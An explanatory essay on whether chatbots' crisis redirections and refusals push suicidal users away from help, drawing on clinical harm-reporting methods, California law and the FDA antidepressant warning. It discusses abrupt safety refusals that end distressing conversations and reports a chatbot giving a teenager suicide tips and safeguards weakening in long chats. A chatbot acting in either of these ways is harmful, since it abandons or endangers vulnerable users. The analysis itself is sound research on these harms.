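# Counting the harm caused by safety interventions that make vulnerable users leave

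## What happens when a chatbot redirects a person in crisis, and in what ways can they leave?

When a user writes about wanting to die, general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude usually urge them to contact a crisis line, a clinician or someone they trust. Developers regard this response as a safety measure, and for some people it probably works. Others drop the subject, close the program or give up on getting help. If the response drove them away, it may have caused what physicians call iatrogenic harm, which comes from a treatment and not from the illness. Such harm is hard to count because few evaluations follow people after they leave.

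In a hypothetical case, a woman who has been using a chatbot to plan her household budget writes late one evening that she sees no way out of her debts and has been thinking about killing herself. The chatbot replies that it is sorry she is in so much pain, and that she can call or text 988, the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, at any hour. She reads the reply and closes the chat window.

A reviewer would pass this transcript because the reply acknowledged what she had disclosed, was kind, contained nothing dangerous and named a suitable service. Nobody knows what she did next. The transcript would end at the same line whether she called the number, woke her sister or decided that there was no point in telling anyone.

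Published reviews praise much the same conduct. Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, praised Claude for showing crisis resources and for holding firm "even when users push back or try to change the subject". However, these users were testers, who stay to read the next reply after pushing back, while a person in distress can leave.

### Redirection and refusal

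Crisis-response behaviour is what a chatbot says and does once a user shows signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other acute danger. It includes redirection, which means urging the user to seek help outside the conversation, such as from a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person. It also includes refusal, which means declining to continue on the subject the user raised, with or without a redirection.

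A chatbot can direct a user to outside help and still keep talking. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) includes a sample reply to a frightened user with delusional beliefs. The reply suggests a doctor, a friend or a text to 988, then asks what feels most frightening and offers to continue the conversation. Other replies give a phone number and close the topic. John Torous, who directs the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, described the usual chatbot answer to a suicidal user as "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else" in an interview with Hepburn, *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*. He was discussing models that companies have since replaced, and chatbots now more often keep the conversation open.

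Withholding dangerous information differs from refusal as defined here, because a chatbot can decline to give instructions and still talk about the person's distress. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive language instead, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). This distinction is often missing from statistics. Anthropic found that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of coaching or counselling conversations, typically for safety reasons, but that figure does not separate conversations in which Claude turned down one request from those in which it closed the topic.

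### Why chatbots redirect

Part of the reason is a record of serious failures. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips. His family sued OpenAI. The company called the death a tragedy but denied responsibility, arguing that he had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use. According to PolitiFact, seven other parties sued OpenAI in November 2025, and a mother had sued the maker of the companion app Character.AI a year earlier over the death of her 14-year-old son. That company also denied the allegations.

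OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training can degrade as a conversation grows. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might correctly name a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, then many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The company has since reported better reliability in long conversations. Even so, staying with a chatbot is not automatically safe. A person who leaves after a redirection may lose support, but may also avoid a conversation that would have become harmful.

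Anthropic tells users that Claude is no substitute for professional mental health care and is not intended to diagnose or treat anyone. A chatbot cannot sit with a person or examine them, and in August 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The chatbot could therefore only name a service and leave the person in distress to contact it, at a moment when doing so may be hardest. OpenAI said at the time that it was exploring one-click access to emergency services and messages to trusted contacts, which would make reaching help quicker. Alerts to third parties can also fail. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on alerts that did not reach parents.

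### What California law requires

California's Senate Bill 243, which regulates companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. It defines these chatbots as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. It exempts bots used only for customer service or productivity, along with certain video-game characters and voice-controlled speakers.

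*Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), as enacted, prohibits operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, and operators must publish details of the protocol on their websites. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

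Starting on 1 July 2027, each operator must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referral notifications it issued in the preceding calendar year. It must also describe its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation, and for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions. The report may include only this information, and no personal information about users. The office will post the data online.

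A count of referrals is difficult to interpret. It may rise because more users are in crisis, because the operator has made its detector more sensitive, or because the same person has received the notification several times. The required report would not distinguish a user who called the hotline from one who never spoke of the matter again. An earlier draft of the bill, as described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have required operators to report how often suicidal ideation occurred and to undergo regular third-party audits. The frequency figure would have put the referrals in proportion, but it would not have shown what users did after the conversation. The restriction on personal information protects users, and operators can still study outcomes by other means, but the statute gives them much less reason to do so than to issue referrals.

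A second law, signed on 10 September 2026 and named after Adam Raine, keeps the referral duty and adds a crisis protocol for users under 18 from July 2027. Lecher reported that operators would have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat must notify the parent, if the accounts are linked and the notice would not endanger the child, or connect the child directly to a crisis line, or do both. The law also requires independent audits, whose reports must document how operators tested their protective measures, but it does not require anyone to trace the children who stopped using the chatbot.

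### How many people this concerns

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure represented about 1.2 million people, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI says a million ChatGPT users talk about suicide* (2025). OpenAI warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods and its users' behaviour changed, and no newer public figure appears to have replaced them.

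At this scale, small percentages matter. If one in a hundred of those 1.2 million people, a purely illustrative rate, gave up on all help because of the reply they received, that would be 12,000 people in one week. Multiplying by 52 would not give a yearly total, since the same person may appear in many weeks.

The 0.15% is a base rate, the share of a whole population that has a given condition. A low base rate makes detection difficult. Among a million users, 1,500 would be in crisis, and a detector that catches 90% of them would find 1,350. If it also wrongly flagged just 1% of the other users, it would add 9,985 false positives, which would make up 88% of everyone flagged. OpenAI compared the problem to testing for a rare disease. When a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false positives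 because a stricter detector would miss more people in danger.

Users wrongly flagged as being in crisis also leave. A novelist who receives a hotline number while drafting a sad chapter may switch to another product in irritation. An evaluation would overstate the danger of redirection if it counted the novelist together with the woman in the invented case, and would miss the danger if it assumed every departing user was like the novelist.

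### The ways of leaving

"Disengagement" means leaving after an intervention, but the word is too broad to use alone because a person can drop the subject, end the session, stop using the product or withdraw from all help. They can also switch to another system or conceal their risk by staying in contact but no longer disclosing suicidal thoughts.

| Response | What the person does | What the operator can see |
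|---|---|---|
| Leaving the subject | Goes on chatting about something else | An ordinary conversation |
| Leaving the session | Closes the window, and may come back | A session that ended |
| Leaving the product | Stops using the chatbot for good | An inactive account, after some weeks |
| Switching systems | Takes the problem to another chatbot | An inactive account, or no change if the person uses both |
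| Leaving all help | Stops seeking support from any service or person | An inactive account, or ordinary use for other purposes |
| Concealment | Stays in contact but hides the suicidal thoughts | A user who seems to have improved |

These responses overlap. The woman with the debts might close the session, switch to a rival chatbot ten minutes later and begin to conceal things by describing her evening more cautiously. She would not have left help altogether, but the first company would see only that her session ended.

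Concealment is the form of leaving that is easiest to mistake for success, and people conceal their thoughts from other people as well as from chatbots. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. A chatbot may be the only confidant for someone in that position, so a reply that makes them stop confiding in it could leave them telling no one. Her death is also a warning against leaving a chatbot as the sole confidant. A response that led her to tell her therapist would have been very valuable, even if she had never used ChatGPT again.

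Some sessions end without the user choosing to leave. When Hepburn typed a message about being suicidal into Claude, she got a notice that she had reached her message limit. California's new law will by default limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and some of them will presumably reach the limit while in crisis. An evaluation should record these endings separately from those the user chose.

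Many departures are good. People close the window because they feel calmer, because a friend has arrived or because they are going to call someone. Redirection is meant to produce that last outcome, but the log records it the same way as a harmful departure. Staying is also ambiguous. A user who keeps typing for two hours may be drawing comfort from the conversation, or may have ignored the advice to call. Follow-up studies are needed to find out what redirected people do, because session length cannot show it.

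### Terms from clinical trials

Medical researchers have long had to deal with patients who disappear, so their terms are useful here. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to different treatments by chance, so that the groups are alike on average before treatment begins. The control group receives the alternative against which researchers judge the new treatment. In a chatbot trial, the control group would nearly always still get a response. For instance, the chatbot might promptly redirect one group to a crisis number, and give the control group a longer supportive conversation that offers the same number.

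Researchers distinguish dropout, which is failing to complete a study's follow-up, from non-use, which is ceasing to use the intervention. Someone who deletes the app but answers the survey a month later is a non-user but has not dropped out, while someone who chats every day but ignores the survey has dropped out.

Suppose such a trial assigns 500 people to each group. After a month, 200 people in the redirection group answer the survey, and 160 of them (80%) feel better. In the control group, 400 people answer and 280 (70%) feel better. Redirection looks better among those who replied. Intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone as originally assigned, including those who left, so each group keeps its full 500. If none of the missing people improved, the rates are 32% for redirection and 56% for the control group, so the control group did better. If all of them improved, the rates are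 92% and 76%, and redirection did better. Intention-to-treat analysis determines who is included in the comparison, but it cannot provide the outcomes of the 300 people in the redirection group who never answered, and the result in this example depends on those outcomes.

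## When does medicine count harm as caused by the treatment?

Suppose the researchers traced all 300 people in the redirection group who never answered the survey, and found that 60 of them were worse than before the trial. They still would not know whether the redirection had harmed those 60, because some people in a suicidal crisis get worse whatever a chatbot tells them. Doctors have the same difficulty whenever they treat people who are already ill.

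A patient's depression may deepen during therapy for other reasons, so the harm is iatrogenic only if the therapy contributed to it. A patient who finishes therapy feeling the same has not benefited, but the therapy has done no harm unless it kept them from something better. Error is a separate matter because it concerns what the clinician did, not how the patient fared. A patient may be unharmed when a pharmacist dispenses the wrong dose, or become very ill from the correct one.

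Error and harm can also occur separately in chatbot conversations. If a chatbot gives a British user an American hotline number, it has made an error, but the error does her no harm if she ignores the number and rings her sister. A correct number in a kind reply may still leave another user feeling dismissed and unwilling to confide in anyone again.

### How psychotherapy researchers classify harm

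In 2007 the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld published a list of potentially harmful therapies. Therapists had adopted some of them, such as debriefing people soon after a trauma, to protect patients. He included a therapy only if the harm lasted beyond a brief worsening during treatment and independent teams had replicated the finding. In *Potentially harmful therapies*, Williams, Botanov and colleagues later re-examined the studies behind the list. They checked whether the original researchers had reported their statistics correctly, whether the studies were large enough to detect the effects, and whether the data favoured harm over no effect or benefit. They found evidence of harm from some of the therapies, but most of their measures were ambiguous. Since the evidence is this uncertain even for therapies singled out as potentially harmful, it is unlikely to be firm for chatbot redirection,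 which is much newer.

Lilienfeld's list covers whole treatments. In 2013, the German psychiatrist Michael Linden proposed a classification that starts with what happened to one patient. *Side effects of the metacognitive training for depression* and *Adverse effects of psychotherapy* both give versions of his terms, and the table below applies them to invented cases of redirection.

| Term | Meaning | Example after a redirection |
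|---|---|---|
| Unwanted event | Anything bad that happens during or after treatment, whatever the cause | A user loses her job the next day |
| Adverse treatment reaction, or side effect | An unwanted event caused by correctly applied treatment | A clear, kind referral makes a user feel dismissed, and she stops confiding in people |
| Malpractice reaction | An unwanted event caused by incorrectly applied treatment | A user calls the number, finds it disconnected and gives up |
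| Non-response | No meaningful improvement, with or without the treatment as the cause | A user calls the hotline and feels the same afterwards |
| Deterioration | Meaningful worsening, with or without the treatment as the cause | A user's suicidal thoughts grow stronger over the following week |

Linden, Strauß and colleagues write in *Definition und entscheidungsschritte in der bestimmung und Erfassung von nebenwirkungen von Psychotherapie* that no definition of side effects is generally accepted. They list four judgements that an assessor has to make. To count as a side effect, the event must have happened during or after the treatment, it must be unwanted, the treatment must be a plausible cause, and the treatment must have been adequate.

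It is hard to judge whether a chatbot has redirected a user adequately because there is no settled clinical standard for doing so. A reply can meet California's referral requirement and still be clumsy. The distinction between errors and side effects matters because they need different remedies. A developer can fix an error such as a disconnected phone number, but a side effect will persist even when the chatbot does everything properly, so someone has to weigh it against the good the redirection does.

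### Judging a single case

A clinician who suspects that a treatment has harmed a patient considers the timing, whether the treatment could plausibly have had that effect, and what else might explain it. The timing fits for the woman with the debts, who closed the window just after reading the reply. Being told to call a stranger could plausibly have made her feel turned away. But the transcript does not rule out that she was exhausted, that her husband walked in, or that she had written all she wanted to.

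With some drugs, a doctor can stop the treatment to see whether a rash fades, then restart it to see whether the rash returns. Nobody could responsibly run this test on a suicidal person, and her state would differ on a second night anyway. An interviewer could usefully ask her why she left, but she may not know whether she would have stayed if the chatbot had answered differently.

Expert judgement has limits even with full clinical records. Astill Wright, Monk-Cunliffe and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment*, reviewed 77 studies in which people with depression or bipolar disorder regularly recorded their moods. Two psychiatrists judged whether each adverse event might be related to the monitoring. The team left relapses out of its pooled analysis because rates of 40% to 60% seemed too high for monitoring to explain. That is a fair judgement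 about most of the relapses, but monitoring could still have caused a few, which would be hard to detect against such a high background rate. The same problem arises with chatbots because every session eventually ends, with or without a redirection.

Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023) point out in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* that assessors can also be biased if they know which treatment a patient received. Someone reading a chatbot transcript can always see whether the chatbot redirected the user.

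### Comparing groups

A randomised trial can show that a treatment caused harm without explaining each case. Researchers compare the rates of bad outcomes in the treated and control groups and, allowing for chance, attribute any excess in the treated group to the treatment. Between 5% and 10% of adults in trials of psychological treatments finish worse off than they began, according to *No pain, no gain revisited*, but some of them would have deteriorated anyway. If 8% get worse with a treatment and 5% get worse without it, the excess is three people in every hundred. If both figures are 8%, the trial gives no sign that the treatment caused harm overall.

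*Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* shows why the control group matters. At follow-up, 48 of the 211 people in the app group who supplied data (22.7%) reported suicidal thoughts. In the control group, 75 of 307 (24.4%) did too, so the comparison gives no indication that the app was responsible. This is weak reassurance, because the researchers had these data for only 40.3% of the app group and 58.8% of the control group. If the app had upset people so much that they stopped answering, they would be missing from the comparison.

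The same method could show whether redirection makes people leave. Suppose a developer runs the trial outlined earlier, comparing quick redirection with a longer supportive conversation, with 1,000 suicidal users in each group. Within ten minutes, 300 people in the redirection group have left the session, compared with 220 in the control group. Tiredness, interruptions and dead batteries should be about equally common in both groups, so they cannot easily explain the 80 extra departures.

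The trial would not reveal which 80 of the 300 left because of the redirection, and reading all 300 transcripts would not reveal it either. The figure is also a net one:

excess departures = people driven away − people persuaded to stay

An excess of 80 could mean that redirection drove away 80 people and kept nobody, or that it drove away 130 and kept 50 who would otherwise have left. If chance played no part, at least 80 people left because of redirection in either case. The excess does not measure how many of them came to harm.

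Comparing users whom a chatbot redirected with users it did not would be much less convincing than a randomized trial. Chatbots redirect the people who seem to be in most danger, and those people may be more likely to leave whatever the chatbot says. Random assignment avoids this problem, so a trial can determine whether redirection causes users like its participants to leave, though it cannot determine why a particular user left.

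### How trials record harm

Trials collect bad events first and look for causes afterwards. Abdel Shaheed, Maher and colleagues (2022), in *Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials*, distinguish an adverse event, which is any untoward medical occurrence in a participant, from an adverse reaction, which someone has attributed to the treatment. In *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy*, a trial of self-help for socially anxious students, the researchers recorded fevers and common colds in all three groups, although self-help material is not a plausible cause of either. Recording every event prevents investigators from discarding those that seem unrelated, and comparing the groups can then reveal unexpected effects.

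In their 2022 harms update to CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, Junqueira and colleagues define harms as all the possible adverse consequences of an intervention. They ask researchers to report all harms, including those that investigators do not attribute to the treatment. The update modified 13 items of the main checklist and added three. Under the new items, researchers should explain how they identified outcomes they had not planned to measure, give reasons for leaving any outcome out of the report, and state explicitly when they observed no harms. They also advise against calling a treatment "safe", since the word can suggest that harms are absent when nobody has looked for them properly.

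Serious adverse events form a narrower category. *Efficacy of blended digital and face-to-face psychotherapy compared to enhanced psychotherapy*, a 2026 protocol for a trial in people with distressing physical symptoms, lists seven kinds, including death, attempted suicide, intentional self-injury and unplanned hospitalisation. The list does not include giving up therapy. Trials usually count dropouts separately and may divide them by reason. *Negative Effects during Placebo Treatment*, for example, separates dropouts due to adverse events from those due to lack of effect.

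These reasons can overlap. Junqueira and colleagues acknowledge that people often leave because of both harm and a perceived lack of benefit, and that researchers may be unable to separate the two. A user who closes a chat because the hotline suggestion was "no use" might mean that it hurt, that it was irrelevant, or both. Data are also commonly missing for participants who stop because of harms, so a trial may have the least data on the people whom the treatment hurt most.

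Researchers can also miss harm by checking for it too early. Junqueira and colleagues describe a blood-clotting disorder that appears 5 to 14 days after patients start taking heparin, and a trial that checked for it only on days 1 to 5. A survey the morning after a redirection could miss harm in the same way. If a user has concluded that telling anyone is pointless, the damage may not show until the next crisis, months later.

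Some trials also have a run-in period, in which everyone tries the treatment and researchers exclude those who react badly before the comparison begins. A chatbot company that recruited only long-standing users would unintentionally do something similar, because it would miss the people whom earlier redirections had driven away.

### How often researchers leave harm out

Reporting of harm is poor in medicine generally. Junqueira and colleagues cite evidence that published reports of psychiatric drug trials left out more than half of the deaths and suicides. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) mentions 133 older trial reports, 48% of which gave no information about people who withdrew because of an adverse event.

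Psychotherapy trials have a particularly weak record of monitoring and reporting harm. *Influencing Factors and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Side Effects in Psychotherapy* cites an older analysis of 132 randomised trials, of which only 21% monitored harm and 3% described adverse events. A 2025 review of cognitive behavioural therapy for women during pregnancy or after birth, *A Systematic Review of Factors Associated With Treatment Engagement and Outcome*, suggests that the problem persists, since 13 studies (68.4%) did not say whether any adverse events had occurred. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* found incomplete reporting even in trials of therapy assisted by the drug MDMA, where one would expect close attention to risk. The median trial met half of the CONSORT Harms recommendations, and none met more than 64%.

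Digital treatments are the nearest equivalent to a chatbot, and most studies of them also omit harms. Munir, Dallison and colleagues (2026), in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, examined 37 studies of self-guided programmes for young people. Only 12 (32.4%) described how they assessed adverse events, and only 8 (21.6%) reported them as an outcome. One of the studies that did neither tested XiaoE, a therapy chatbot, on 148 university students with depression. Munir and colleagues warn that without a clinician in contact with users, worsening symptoms, suicidal thoughts or disengagement may go unnoticed.

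Astill Wright and colleagues found that only 15 of their 77 mood-monitoring studies (19%) reported adverse events, and those 15 did so through attrition numbers, that is, by counting people who left. This method misses everyone who had a bad experience but stayed, including anyone who began to conceal how they felt. An evaluation of redirection that counted only departures would miss similar harm.

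*The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials*, a review of 91 publicly funded British trials, points out that when a trial report mentions no adverse events, there may have been none, or nobody may have recognised or recorded them. The low figures reported for digital treatments are therefore not evidence that these treatments do little harm.

### Is leaving itself a harm?

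Some researchers have in effect counted leaving as harm. *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* describes a small trial in which nobody who finished had deteriorated significantly. When the researchers counted missing participants as having deteriorated, the rate rose to 11% (four people) in the treatment group and stayed at zero in the control group. The 11% is a worst-case figure and doesn't show what happened to those four people.

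Three hypothetical users receive the same redirection late at night and close the chat within a minute. The first calls a friend, who comes over and stays until morning. Redirection is meant to produce this kind of departure, so it would be wrong to count it as harm.

The second user goes to bed, wakes up feeling much as she did before and goes to work. *Mostly harmless?* cites the World Health Organization's definition of adverse effects as unpleasant consequences of treatment that involve suffering or impair a person's functioning. She has had none so far. She may still have lost something, if another half hour of conversation would have helped her or if she is now less willing to tell anyone the next time. An evaluation would have to measure those losses, because her closing the window does not show that either occurred.

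The third attempts suicide two hours later. A trial would have to report this as a serious adverse event whatever the cause. His departure could have contributed to the attempt, if the reply convinced him that nobody would listen and he then had no one to talk him out of it. Or it could have been only a sign of danger, if he had already decided to act before he read the reply and the same worsening crisis caused both the departure and the attempt.

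A trial could narrow this down. If redirection increased departures but not suicide attempts or distress, and the trial was large enough to detect a difference in attempts, which are rare, most of the extra departures were probably harmless. If it increased those outcomes too, redirection would be doing harm, though not necessarily by making people leave, since a reply can also humiliate someone who stays. Evaluators should therefore record departures and follow them up, but not count them as harms in themselves. The strongest candidate for an exception is leaving all help, because a person who has given up on every source of support has lost something they may soon need, even if they feel no worse that week.

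### Abrupt refusal secondary harm

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) define "abrupt refusal secondary harm" as psychological harm that results when a chatbot's safety protocols abruptly end an emotionally charged conversation, especially without a transition or guided closure. They regard this harm as iatrogenic. They suggest that it may appear as confusion, shame, helplessness or a sense of abandonment, and may contribute to lasting disengagement from AI or from human support.

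The argument draws on attachment theory, which psychologists developed to describe the bond between infants and caregivers and later extended to adult relationships, including those with therapists. Under counselling ethics, a therapist who suddenly ends treatment without a transition has abandoned the client. Ni and Yang argue that such an ending can revive old insecurities, particularly in people with a history of rejection, trauma or depression. They also borrow the idea of a rupture, a breakdown in the bond between therapist and client that leads to mistrust or stalled progress unless the two repair it. They suggest that someone who has confided in a chatbot for weeks may feel a refusal in much the same way.

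It is uncertain whether the comparison holds. Ni and Yang accept that a chatbot and its user have no therapeutic alliance because they lack shared goals, informed consent and professional accountability. A refusal from software might hurt less than one from a therapist because no person is rejecting the user. It might also hurt more if the user turned to the chatbot because everyone else had let them down. Attachment theory makes the second possibility plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

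Ni and Yang present a conceptual framework without outcome data. Their main illustration is an anonymised post on the Chinese social network RedNote. The user described "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automated safety warning interrupted the conversation, and was distressed and isolated afterwards. The timing is consistent with harm from the warning, and the mechanism is plausible. But the warning appeared because the conversation already involved trauma and self-harm, which could have caused the distress by themselves. Ni and Yang make no definite causal claim, and call for studies that isolate the harm a refusal adds to a user's existing vulnerabilities. They disclose that Ni founded a technology organisation that works on AI in education and mental health.

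The concept is also narrower than the problem of people leaving. It covers conversations that the chatbot ends, but the woman with the debts was redirected and ended the conversation herself. Users can suffer this kind of harm and keep using the product, or leave after a gentle reply that Ni and Yang would approve of. Ni and Yang blame how chatbots deliver refusals, which implies that better delivery would reduce the harm, and they outline a staged, more compassionate way of refusing. They want randomised trials of it to check whether the extra steps prolong high-risk conversations, a sensible precaution because safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

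## Have protective measures driven people out of care before?

Ni and Yang describe a plausible way for a refusal to hurt someone, but they have no outcome data. Researchers know more about older protective measures. Regulators have warned patients about drugs, legislatures have required therapists to report danger, and doctors have detained people who seemed likely to hurt themselves. Some of these measures led people to give up treatment or say less about themselves. It is harder to establish that anyone was harmed as a result. Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about whether a warning about antidepressants caused such harm.

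### The warning on antidepressants

In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to warn that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. In October 2004 it required a boxed warning on the drugs' labels, and later extended the warning to young adults. The FDA wanted doctors to monitor young patients more closely.

The warning was based on trial evidence. Specialists at Columbia University had reclassified the adverse events in 23 placebo-controlled trials without knowing who had taken the drug. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) reports that the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.71 times as high on antidepressants as on placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide, but this is limited reassurance because most of the trials had excluded people who were actively suicidal, and participants saw clinicians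 far more often than ordinary patients do.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, examined what happened after the warnings using records from 11 health plans, which covered about 1.1 million adolescents, 1.4 million young adults and 5 million older adults. For each age group, they projected the trend in antidepressant use from before the warnings and compared it with actual use from 2005 to 2010. They left out the 15 months in which the FDA issued its advisories and the press covered them most heavily. This design, an interrupted time series, can distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one already under way, but it cannot rule out that something else happened at the same time.

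The researchers did the same for suicide attempts. Because hospital codes for deliberate self-harm were incomplete, they used hospital or emergency treatment for poisoning by psychiatric drugs as a proxy. The table gives their estimates for the second year after the warnings.

| Group | Antidepressant use, against the earlier trend | Poisonings, against the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| Adolescents (10–17) | Down 31.0% (696 fewer users per 100,000) | Up 21.7% (2 more per 100,000) |
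| Girls in that group | Down 34.6% (892 fewer) | Up 1.7%, within the range of chance |
| Boys in that group | Down 26.2% (507 fewer) | Up 104.3% (3.9 more) |
| Young adults (18–29) | Down 24.3% (1,216 fewer) | Up 33.7% (4 more) |
| Adults (30–64) | Down 14.5% (1,621 fewer) | Up 5.2%, within the range of chance |

Among 2.5 million young people, this came to about 77 additional poisonings. Suicides did not change in any age group. Lu and colleagues suggested that untreated depression might explain the poisonings, since earlier studies had found no compensating rise in psychotherapy or other treatments.

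Critics first attacked the use of poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts. The BMJ's *Antidepressants, FDA warnings, and suicide under the microscope . . . again* (2014) describes seven letters that challenged the study. Lu and colleagues had cited a validation study in which 79.7% of such poisonings were suicide attempts. Spielmans and colleagues point out that this figure came from patients in British Columbia. Among the American patients in the same validation study it was 67.2%, so about a third of the poisonings were something else. Two of the researchers who had validated the proxy co-wrote one of the letters. They objected to this use of it and listed five other sources of data that showed no rise in attempts or suicides. They ended by complaining that "sounding unnecessary alarms does nothing to protect our young people".

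The proxy also misses about 60% of suicide attempts, but the trend would still be right if it missed the same share every year. A change in the mix of poisonings would be a more serious problem. The psychiatrist Mark Olfson, quoted in PsychiatryOnline (2014), noted that accidental poisonings from stimulants had risen substantially, so a growing drug problem could have produced the same figures. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with poisonings by any drug, the rise persisted among adolescents (13.9%) but disappeared among young adults.

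The figures for boys and girls also fit poorly with the idea that lost treatment caused the poisonings. Antidepressant use fell more among girls, but their poisonings barely changed, while those among boys doubled. Older adults lost more prescriptions per 100,000 people than either younger group and showed no clear rise in poisonings. Boys may be more sensitive to losing treatment, or doctors may have stopped prescribing mainly to older adults who needed it least. But in the simplest version of the argument, attempts should have risen more where more people went untreated, and they did not.

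Spielmans and colleagues also object to the emphasis on relative percentages, since antidepressant use among adolescents changed by less than one percentage point. Both the relative and absolute figures are accurate. Had the earlier trend continued, about 2.3% of adolescents would have been taking an antidepressant in a given quarter, but about 1.6% were. Because use had been rising before the warnings, some of the missing patients had never started treatment. A chatbot's safety policy could likewise deter people who hear about it from ever confiding in a chatbot, and a log of departures would not include them.

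Even if the warnings caused all 77 extra poisonings, most of the young people who went without the drugs did not end up in hospital. The study's figures imply about 24,000 fewer young users, or roughly one extra poisoning for every 300 of them. The true ratio of attempts would be higher because the proxy misses so many. An evaluator who ignored these 24,000 people would have missed the extra poisonings, but counting all of them as harmed would still have greatly exaggerated the harm.

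Ten years later, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*. They found 34 studies and kept the 11 whose designs met their criteria for reducing bias. Several of these found that young people received less mental health care after the warnings, and the reviewers report that marked increases in poisonings and suicide deaths followed. Only one study had measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, as the FDA intended. It found no evidence that they did, but the reviewers urged caution about monitoring because the evidence was scarce. Soumerai concluded that the warnings may now do more harm than good, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

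This review does not independently confirm the 2014 study, because Soumerai, Lu and their colleague Jeanne Madden worked on both, and the review accepts the poisoning proxy that the critics reject. The increase in deaths must come from other studies, because the 2014 study found no such increase.

Claims about deaths have been unreliable in this debate. An influential 2007 paper attributed a 14% rise in youth suicides between 2003 and 2004 to the boxed warning. Spielmans and colleagues point out that the warning did not exist until October 2004, and that the further rise the paper predicted for 2005 did not occur. The paper also cited the Netherlands, where youth suicides rose from 34 to 51 in two years. The next year there were 48. With numbers that small, a few deaths can look like a trend. Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020) make a similar complaint in *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm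 by Young Australians* about how Australian critics of the warning used population studies.

Spielmans and colleagues have the stronger case on whether antidepressants raise the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people, because that evidence comes from randomised trials. The warning could still have done harm, since a drug can increase risk in some patients while a frightening label keeps others from treatment they need. *The FDA “Black Box” Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* describes two depressed patients whose refusal of medication may have put them in greater danger, although nobody can know how they would have fared on it. Goodman and Storch (2020), in a commentary on *Duty to Warn*, praise Spielmans and colleagues for acknowledging that most of the available data are correlational. Goodman was not a neutral judge, having chaired the FDA committee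 whose proceedings led to the warning, but this limitation weakens both sides' arguments.

Some of the lost patients came back. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found that falls in the use of the main class of antidepressants in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were temporary, and that use doubled between 2000 and 2010. Even a temporary absence can be dangerous if the person is suicidal during it. Someone who leaves a chatbot late at night and returns the following month may have needed help well before then.

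Spielmans and colleagues also describe a counting problem that could affect any trial of redirection. In a publicly funded trial of 439 depressed adolescents, 10 of the 109 taking the antidepressant fluoxetine (9.2%) had a suicidal event in the first 12 weeks, compared with 3 of the 112 on placebo (2.7%). A later report covered 36 weeks and counted events by each person's original group. The totals were 16 for fluoxetine and 12 for placebo, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. However, nine of the 12 people in the placebo group who had events were taking an antidepressant at the time, because they had left the trial or finished its placebo phase.

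Intention-to-treat analysis normally keeps people who leave from distorting a comparison. Here it hid a likely harm, because people who left the control group took up the treatment being tested. In a chatbot trial, someone assigned to the longer supportive conversation might switch to a rival product that immediately redirects them. If the redirection drove them away from help, the analysis would attribute that harm to the supportive conversation.

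### Breaking confidentiality

Doctors and therapists promise patients confidentiality but make exceptions for serious danger. A patient who knows about the exceptions may say less.

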